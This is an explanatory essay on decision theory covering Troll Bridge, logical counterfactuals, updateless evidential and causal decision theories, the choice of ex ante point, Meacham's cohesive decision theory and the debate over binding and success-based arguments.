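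Demski considers a learner that faces the problem repeatedly and forms its beliefs by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improve as it computes. The learner sometimes explores by acting at random, and the troll punishes it for crossing on those rounds. It may cross successfully many times, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. Demski omits the derivation for this case, which he says is more complicated.

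Updateless EDT crosses only if the agent evaluates its policies before it finds the proof and has sensible beliefs at that point. If its early credence in an explosion given crossing were 60%, crossing would be worth −2 and the agent would stay off the bridge. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* says that he would tell himself he is generally reasonable, decide to cross and stop thinking. Demski replies that EDT has no rule for when to stop. The proof is short, so an agent may already have found it by the time it considers stopping. But an agent that stops very early will rely on poor beliefs, because it needs some time to form reasonable ones.

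The commenter then suggests that the agent could restore its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof and avoid that line of thought in future. Demski is sceptical, because an agent that restored exactly the same state would find the proof again. If it changed something to prevent this, it would be using what it had learned, and the altered state would no longer be ignorant in the relevant way.

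He gives an example in which successfully returning to ignorance is the worst outcome. Omega rewards one particular act and punishes every other act, but only if the agent has realised that Omega is doing this. An agent that realises this and then erases the thought still gets punished, and no longer remembers how to earn the reward.

This ex ante point is also harder to locate than one defined by an observation. The homeowner could evaluate her policy as if the letter hadn't arrived, but D follows from the two programs, which the agent knew from the start. Whether a moment comes before the proof depends only on the order of the agent's calculations, so two agents with the same evidence may reach the proof at different times.

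### Whether the evidential agent has made a mistake

One commenter restates the first agent's reasoning so that it sounds sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that the bridge will blow up and that it should not cross.

Demski replies with a chess example. A player could move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. It would be absurd for her to reject this move on the grounds that only bad players put their queens in danger and that bad players would bungle the next few moves. She should judge the move by its consequences before deciding what it shows about her ability.

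After some discussion he concedes part of this. If a player's skill varies from day to day, a foolish-looking move can be good evidence that her next moves will be bad. He still objects if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes she expects to make after it. He also accepts that the proof-based agent may have an independent reason to stay off the bridge, since it never takes risks and can't prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent doesn't have this reason, so he thinks the argument should focus on that version.

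Another commenter distinguishes deciding from observing. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent itself shouldn't use that inference to decide, because the state of its logic determines what it does, not the other way round. Demski agrees, and says EDT goes wrong because it evaluates an act as if it were just another observation.

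Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based decision theory think the problem is unfair, because they find it perfectly reasonable for this agent to think that its act controls whether PA is consistent. He considers this the crux of the dispute about proof-based agents.

Stuart noted that the original proof fails if the agent crosses when it finds no proof at all. Demski answers by having the troll destroy the bridge in that case too. He argues that tailoring the troll to the agent is fair because supporters of the theory in question should themselves agree that the agent's reason for crossing was bad.

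This can't justify every troll. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski requires that the agent be unable to cross no matter what beliefs it starts with, and that it still seem to have a way out. A troll that only punishes random exploration fails the first requirement, because a learner that starts out expecting safe crossings will keep crossing and keep succeeding. A troll that also punishes any agent without a record of successful crossings fails the second, because no agent could build up that record.

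In 2019, Demski also considered the response that Troll Bridge may be too hard and that no theory of rational choice should have to solve it. The LessWrong author who argued that updateless CDT defects against near-copies accepts that people take Troll Bridge to favour updateless CDT, but finds its lesson unclear.

Someone who accepts that the evidential agent makes a mistake still can't simply remove the chicken rule. Without the rule, an agent that expects to stay off the bridge can prove that crossing would be disastrous, because anything follows from a false supposition, and then stay off because of that proof. The rule is meant to prevent this kind of bad proof, but Troll Bridge shows that it allows another. Demski thinks that avoiding both may require a full theory of logical counterfactuals.

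### Counterfactuals that allow crossing

The example began as an objection to one such theory, the idea that the length of a proof could show which consequences of an act are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program that pays 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent, 0 for action 1 if it isn't, and 5 for action 2, with no bridge or troll. According to Demski, the proof-length idea generalises the chicken rule and so leads to the same problem.

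*Passing Troll Bridge* tries to get a logical inductor across the bridge by changing how it responds to proofs. Logical induction works like a market in which simple trading programs bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The post's payoffs are 1 for crossing safely, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying off the bridge. It argues that the agent probably fails if a statement's price jumps to 100% as soon as a proof appears. The standard method may fail too, because traders can place enormous bets on a statement once it has a proof.

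The author therefore limits the size of each bet and adds a wealthy trader that buys whenever the estimated value of crossing falls too low. This keeps the estimate above 0.505, so the agent prefers crossing to staying off. Crossing is in fact the better choice except on exploration rounds, so traders who bet against it should eventually run short of money. The argument depends on assumptions about the order in which proofs appear and on a gambling result that the author expects to hold but hasn't proved. The author calls the design "horribly hacky". Because it includes a trader whose purpose is to make the agent cross, it hardly explains why crossing is right.

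In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects to solutions that loosen the connection between beliefs and proofs. Tightening the connection again would improve the agent's beliefs but lead to a worse decision. These solutions don't explain why the agent should leave it loose in this one case.

His own proposal keeps beliefs fully responsive to proofs but calculates the values of acts separately. Suppose the agent's counterfactual values are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off, and suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10. The conditional value of crossing would then be −10, but the agent would still cross because its counterfactual value is 10. It would be crossing because crossing looked best, so the troll would leave the bridge intact. The argument therefore never reaches line 6, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. Since there is no proof that crossing brings −10, the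 conditional value of crossing can be 10 as well. The two kinds of value differ only in the hypothetical case where such a proof exists.

Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in practice because he has argued that one can make the agent lose money by betting if they differ. But his example simply assigns crossing the value 10, and he says he hasn't yet constructed a theory that would lead an agent to that value.

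One difficulty is that rules loose enough to permit crossing may also permit two-boxing. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and possibly $10 in the large one. An agent that believes in ordinary physical causation takes only the large box as an experiment, finds $10, and concludes that taking both would have paid $11. A rival hypothesis predicts $1 for taking both, but no one ever observes the result of an act not taken, so the agent can keep its belief forever.

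He suggests cancelling bets about acts the agent doesn't take, so that only predictions about the chosen act win or lose money. To cross the bridge, the agent would also have to stop these bets from following a proof that crossing is bad, which would mean giving up the usual definition of conditional probability. He presents this as a problem to solve, and is unsure how far the result would support the evidential view.

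In the comments, someone else claims to have a straightforward theory of logical counterfactuals under which an agent crosses the bridge and cooperates with itself in a prisoner's dilemma. The commenter says the theory isn't fully formalised and doesn't cover learning. Demski's example and the modified market both build in the value of crossing, but this proposal isn't detailed enough to tell whether it does too.

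Demski lists Troll Bridge with Newcomb's problem as a question about counterfactuals, and doesn't rely on an ex ante evaluation to solve it. He treats logical updatelessness as a separate open problem that includes XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) sketches conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would preserve their own properties over time. It notes that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for agents that had to prove their actions met some criterion, and that Stuart Armstrong had observed that agents reasoning with probabilities don't face the same obstacle. But reasoning with probabilities isn't enough in Troll Bridge, because the probabilistic agent accepts the same kind of proof and doesn't cross.

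## Which ex ante point to use, and whether it binds the later agent

Troll Bridge had no obvious ex ante point, because the harmful proof could appear at any stage of the agent's calculations. Most other problems have several. Neither updateless theory includes a rule for choosing one, and what the agent does often depends on which one is used.

### Four candidates

Suppose an agent faces Drescher's transparent boxes at age thirty, but the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. The agent can see $1,000,000 in box B and must decide whether to leave the $1,000 in box A.

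| Ex ante point | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT | What the point leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the agent looks | Leaves the $1,000 | Takes it | When a problem begins |
| The agent's first moment | Leaves it, unless the agent was born knowing what is in the box | Takes it | What an agent believes at its first moment |
| Hypothetical credences without evidence | Leaves it | Depends on what the imagined choice can cause | Which credences are the right ones |
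| Before all observation and before the forecast | Leaves it | Leaves it, if the imagined choice causes the forecast | Who is choosing |

The first row stays closest to the agent's actual situation. Demski once suggested a similar standard, that a choice should do well according to the prior for the decision problem under consideration. William MacAskill quotes this suggestion and objects with an example in which he chooses between two sandwiches. His prior was that he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. If the prior is the standard, he should apparently still choose avocado.

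The objection works only if his policies can't depend on the tasting. If the prior gave avocado a 60% chance of being his favourite, "take avocado" gets him his favourite 60% of the time, while "take whichever tasted better" always does. An agent that goes back to earlier beliefs must therefore also compare policies that respond to everything it has learned since. But this doesn't settle whether a problem begins with the offer or with the forecast, and updateless CDT gives different answers from these two points.

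Demski used the agent's first moment to define both theories, and that is at least a definite time. But an agent may already know too much at that moment. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a Newcomb problem in which the agent's initial credences already encode what is in the boxes. An evidential agent then takes both boxes even if it can commit itself at its first moment. Meacham doesn't count this as a failure, because the agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich.

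Meacham's own proposal can do without an actual first moment. He defines a comprehensive strategy, CS, as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its current utilities and the acts available. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, with ic standing for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities. The colon stands for either conditional probability, which gives an evidential theory, or a causal supposition, which gives a causal one. The agent should perform whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem.

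Taking "initial" literally seems arbitrary to Meacham, since it is unclear why an agent's first credences should matter more than, say, its last. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. He credits Dennis Whitcomb with another option, which is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The ur-prior proposal inherits an old dispute over whether everyone has the same ur-priors, as objective Bayesians think, or whether they can differ from one agent to another, as subjective Bayesians think.

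The formula above also uses the agent's initial utilities, so an agent that once cared about everyone's happiness and now cares only about money would have to serve its old values. Meacham gives a second version that uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial credences the agent now thinks it might have had.

### Choosing before there was anyone to choose

Updateless EDT requires only ur-priors, but updateless CDT also requires an account of what the policy can cause. That depends on when the policy is chosen, and ur-priors don't specify a time. Meacham says that his rule prescribes what the agent would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. A causal agent who binds herself at birth cannot influence a forecast made before then. For her to leave the $1,000, we have to imagine her choosing before the forecast, when she did not yet exist.

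The do-operator can represent an intervention before the agent's birth even if nobody performed it, but we still have to specify which variable it sets. Suppose a gene fully determines the agent's policy, and the predictor reads the gene. If we set the gene, the forecast changes with it, and leaving the $1,000 is better. If we set the policy and leave the gene alone, the contents of box B don't change, and taking the $1,000 is better. Both interventions can happen "before birth", so choosing that early date doesn't determine which one to use.

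The shape of the graph does not settle which ex ante point to use either. The smoking lesion problem has a graph of the same shape as the predictor case. If updateless CDT may set the gene in the predictor case, it may also set the gene in the lesion case, and it would then abstain from smoking to avoid cancer. A defender could reply that the predictor looks at the gene only because the gene reveals the choice, while the lesion causes cancer for reasons unrelated to choosing. This difference is real, but it concerns why an arrow is in the graph, and the do-operator uses only the arrows.

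One could instead read the supposition as being about a designer who exists before the agent and chooses its policy. A designer can cause forecasts that the agent can't. But the designer's best choice gives the finished agent a reason to act only if the agent has some reason to do what a designer, perhaps an imaginary one, would have wanted.

### The argument for going as early as possible

Moving the evaluation point earlier has helped both theories in most of the problems so far. Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this holds generally: deciding earlier is always at least as good as deciding later, if one of the options is to decide later. An early agent can adopt the policy "wait, learn more, then do what looks best", so it loses nothing by choosing early, and it may gain influence over anyone who predicts it.

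This comparison relies on the early agent's own beliefs, which may be bad. An invented example shows how much depends on them. Omega repeats the counterfactual mugging offer many times, tossing the coin again each time and making a new forecast. The agent isn't sure whether the coin is fair or has two tails. Ranked from before all the forecasts, a policy of paying on the next tails, after n tails in a row, is worthwhile on either theory if

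P(fair) × 2⁻ⁿ × $4,950 > P(two tails) × $100

If an agent's early beliefs gave the two possibilities even odds, it pays six times and then stops. If they gave the two-tailed coin a chance of one in a million, it pays 26 times. If they gave that coin no chance, it pays forever. An updateless policy can respond to evidence, but the agent's early beliefs determine how fast. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page describes updateless decision theory as working well in well-defined problems that had a high prior probability, but in some senses not learning.

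Demski is more worried about beliefs about logic and mathematics. Logical induction, the best theory he knows of for such beliefs, guarantees essentially nothing about their quality after a short computation. An agent that chooses its policy early needs at least to understand how poor its early beliefs are, so that it will choose to wait. He reports that nobody has found a prior that ensures this.

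The argument from options also considers only one agent. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers the other to swerve. An updateless driver has an advantage over an updateful one, who will swerve on learning that the other won't. But two updateless drivers enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to settle a policy before the other does, but also wants to know how the other will respond. Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an act, and the race leaves each driver less time to do it.

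Agents that want to cooperate may also fail to do so because they evaluate policies from different starting points. Suppose the guard and the inmate from the asymmetric prisoner's dilemma come from different builders, and each assumes that both will follow the policy it ranks first. The guard ranks policies as if it had a 90% chance of becoming the guard. Defecting only as guard then scores 4.9 and cooperating in both roles scores 3.9, so it defects. The inmate uses even odds and cooperates. The guard gets 6 and the inmate gets −5. Meacham sketches a global version of his theory that ranks assignments of strategies to all possible agents from a single objective ur-prior. This would give the guard and the inmate the same starting point, but only if such a prior exists and both agents can find it.

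Demski still thinks it wise to be updateless about empirical facts, but being updateless about logical facts doesn't seem to him to make sense. He is uncomfortable with this distinction and suspects there is no clean line between the two kinds of fact. The policy that got an evidential agent across Troll Bridge required updatelessness about logical facts. Demski mentions, as one alternative, an agent that learns to act as an updateless agent would, without committing itself to a fixed prior.

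### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

An early agent may also be unaware of a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it later becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed its policy.

In their main example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that foresees her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. If it swerves, daring is worth 0 to her. If it dares, swerving is worth −1 and daring is worth −10, because they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would dare whatever it does, and dares if it foresees that she would then swerve. Against a normal predictor, a policy of always daring is therefore worth 0, and a policy of swerving when it dares is worth −1.

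But the predictor might be "crazy", meaning that it dares regardless of Alice's policy. If the probability of this is p, always daring is worth −10p and backing down is still worth −1, so Alice should back down if p is above 10%. Suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare, and the possibility occurs to her only after the predictor has dared.

A "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps to its plan. An "open-minded" one asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of what it is aware of now, and then follows the policy that is best by that prior. It revises its prior this way without updating it on what it has seen. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 50%, always daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she decides on 5%, always daring is worth −0.5 and she dares, even though the predictor has already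 dared and an updateful agent would swerve.

A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will dare. She then gets −1 against a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues define a second kind of open-minded agent, which returns to its old policy whenever revising it would let a predictor exploit the agent in this way. That agent always dares, which has an expected value of −5 under the prior of one half that it now accepts. They show that no rule can always be both optimal under the revised prior and immune to exploitation, and they prefer optimality.

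Macé and colleagues' formula for a policy's value allows either conditional probabilities or a causal supposition, so open-mindedness is compatible with both updateless theories. But the date of the original standpoint still matters. They assume that the predictor responds to whatever policy Alice is considering. If Alice instead uses updateless CDT from a point after the predictor has moved, she treats its move as settled. If her credence that it dared is s, always daring is worth −10s and backing down is worth −s, so she plans to back down even if she is sure that the predictor is normal. With updateless EDT, she still plans to dare, as long as she hasn't seen the move.

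It is hard to determine what the revised prior should be. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who reject this as a general rule, because discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. They leave open how an agent should decide which prior it ought to have had. Their Alice nominally decides from an early point, but she uses beliefs that she worked out later.

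### Whether the later agent is bound

Even if everybody agreed on which ex ante point to use, an agent that now sees $1,000,000 in a box could ask why it should care how its policies ranked at that point. An agent that bound itself earlier has no choice left to make, so the dispute is about agents that didn't bind themselves, whether or not they had the chance.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne examined the value of binding in a 2004 paper that Meacham discusses at length. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, all within two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, and the expulsion is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does with the others, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, because one piece never makes the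 difference between a finite and an infinite number. On either theory she therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would take a large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues blame her situation. They say that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this isn't a defect in the agents. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, under which a bad result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves doesn't count against a decision theory.

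He rejects it because a problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem, with more options, and doing well in it doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. Cohesive decision theory avoids the bad result without binding, since it permits Eve to stop without requiring her to have made a plan or to have unusual willpower. A theory that doesn't avoid the result therefore can't be excused on the grounds that no theory could.

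Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that an agent can have reason to carry out a plan because it adopted that plan earlier. Meacham notes that if Eve has committed herself in advance, theories like theirs go further than his own by requiring her to stop. But this reasoning applies only if the agent has actually made a commitment, as the hitchhiker did when she sincerely told the driver that she would pay. Someone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails has made no commitment, so resolute choice gives that person no reason to hand over $100, while evidential cohesive decision theory may.

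In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent that learns of the problem before the prediction should bind itself to one-box if it can. But he denies that one-boxing can be a rational decision. In his view, binding turns the later self into an automaton that takes one box because it is carrying out a plan, without deciding anything.

He develops this idea further in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In the first stage of Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if an almost infallible predictor expected one-boxing. In the second stage, after choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

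| Plan | If predicted to one-box | If predicted to two-box | Value if the predictor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| One-box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet it was right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 | −$25 |

One-boxing and betting that the predictor was right pays $50 less than two-boxing and betting that it was wrong, whichever prediction it made. A causal agent that chooses a whole plan after the prediction will therefore want to bet that the predictor was wrong. But a causal agent at the second stage, after choosing its box or boxes, will bet that the predictor was right, because it almost certainly was. The version of CDT that Schwarz favours one-boxes, bets that the predictor was right and expects $125.

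Schwarz doesn't think that the two perspectives have to match. In his view, an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like somebody else's. Ranking whole plans misrepresents the situation by treating the agent as if it controlled all its acts at once. The table supports him against updateless CDT evaluated between the prediction and the first stage. The top-ranked plan then includes the losing bet, and with an accurate predictor an agent following that theory gets either $75 or −$25, less than Schwarz's agent gets by taking the steps one at a time. The table doesn't count against updateless EDT, which chooses the $125 plan from that point, or against updateless CDT evaluated before the prediction.

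An updateless theorist can reply that an agent disposed to follow its policies does control its later acts. Meacham's cohesive decision theory illustrates a problem with this reply when the disposition is unreliable. An alcoholic enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive results.

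*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* places the question outside decision theory, attributing the disputed recommendations to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. That explains why one might pay a driver or keep a resolution. The explanation is much weaker if the ex ante point is a set of ur-priors, because then there was no past self to cooperate with.

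### Whether success can decide

A more practical response is to ask which agents do best. One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem richer, so evidential theorists ask causal theorists why they aren't rich if they are so smart. The standard answer, from Gibbard and Harper, is that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because, although it shows that causal theorists are consistent, an evidential theorist will deny that an act which reliably comes with $1,000,000 is irrational.

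Causal theorists have also looked for cases where EDT does badly. Arntzenius imagined a ten-game baseball series in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet costs less, so an EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox and loses $7 on average over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average.

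Updateless EDT also gains $7 if it ranks its policies before the announcements. As in XOR blackmail, the misleading correlation appears only when the agent receives the message. Meacham makes the same point about evidential agents that can bind themselves. Causal agents that can bind themselves still do badly against a predictor that made its forecast before they were born. He concludes that if we accept the Binding Principle, the argument from riches favours EDT after all. Updateless theories already include binding, so for them the result doesn't depend on the principle.

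In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) denies that such riches vindicate EDT, because the success does not generalise. Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge is a simple example. A demon works out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if the agent would two-box there. Everyone who faces the demon takes both boxes. Agents that would two-box in Newcomb's problem then get $1,001,000, and agents that would one-box get $1,000.

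Suppose an agent will meet either the ordinary predictor or the demon, and both are infallible. If the agent ranks its policies before either has examined it, both updateless theories recommend committing to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the agent is more than about 50.03% likely to meet the ordinary predictor. If it ranks them after learning that it is in Newcomb's problem, but before the prediction, the demon no longer affects the ranking and both theories recommend one-boxing. Ranking policies from an earlier point can therefore change what either theory recommends, because the ranking then takes into account problems that the agent never meets.

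Schwarz says nobody knows which of the two problems is more likely. One of his readers disagrees, arguing that people constantly decide whether to trust each other by judging character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cooperation may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed measure of how well a decision theory performs, even on a single problem. Each theory does best by its own kind of expected value. In the opaque Newcomb problem, one-boxing has the higher evidential value, and two-boxing has the higher causal value once the predictor has finished. A competition can't settle which measure to use, because the organiser has to choose one when designing it. Comparing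 the winnings of people who freely chose one box or two measures the evidential value. Assigning the choices at random after the predictor has finished measures the causal value. For updateless theories, the organiser must also decide when to assign the policies, which means choosing an ex ante point.

Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni conclude that, in general, "winning" offers very little guidance about which theory to accept. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which theory is better. This stronger claim doesn't follow from the lack of a neutral score, since there could be other kinds of reasons to prefer one theory.

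Intuitions about cases are the usual alternative. Meacham relies on them openly, writing that a version of cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. DiGiovanni objects to this method in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026). He argues that a verdict that one should do something is a claim to have good reasons for doing it, so the verdict can't itself be one of those reasons. Strong intuitions can help people find reasons, but those reasons have to be convincing on their own.

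His examples include the smoking lesion and the prisoner's dilemma between twins. The intuition that one should smoke suggests that choosing isn't about getting good news, but the intuition that one should cooperate with a twin seems to depend on good news. Functional decision theory avoids the conflict by treating a decision-maker as an algorithm with many copies. DiGiovanni doesn't rule out this view, but he thinks people should accept it only if they have independent grounds for believing that they are algorithms. He allows that a strong intuition might be evidence of a reason nobody has yet stated, but he thinks this evidence is weak because there is so little feedback in the field on whether intuitions are right.

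The same test applies to the choice of ex ante point. It would be arguing backwards, in DiGiovanni's sense, to choose ur-priors because they make an agent leave the $1,000, or a date before birth because it makes a causal agent one-box. An agent's real ability to commit itself is a better reason, since it doesn't depend on any particular verdict. But it supports only points within the agent's life, when a causal agent can no longer influence a prediction made before its birth.
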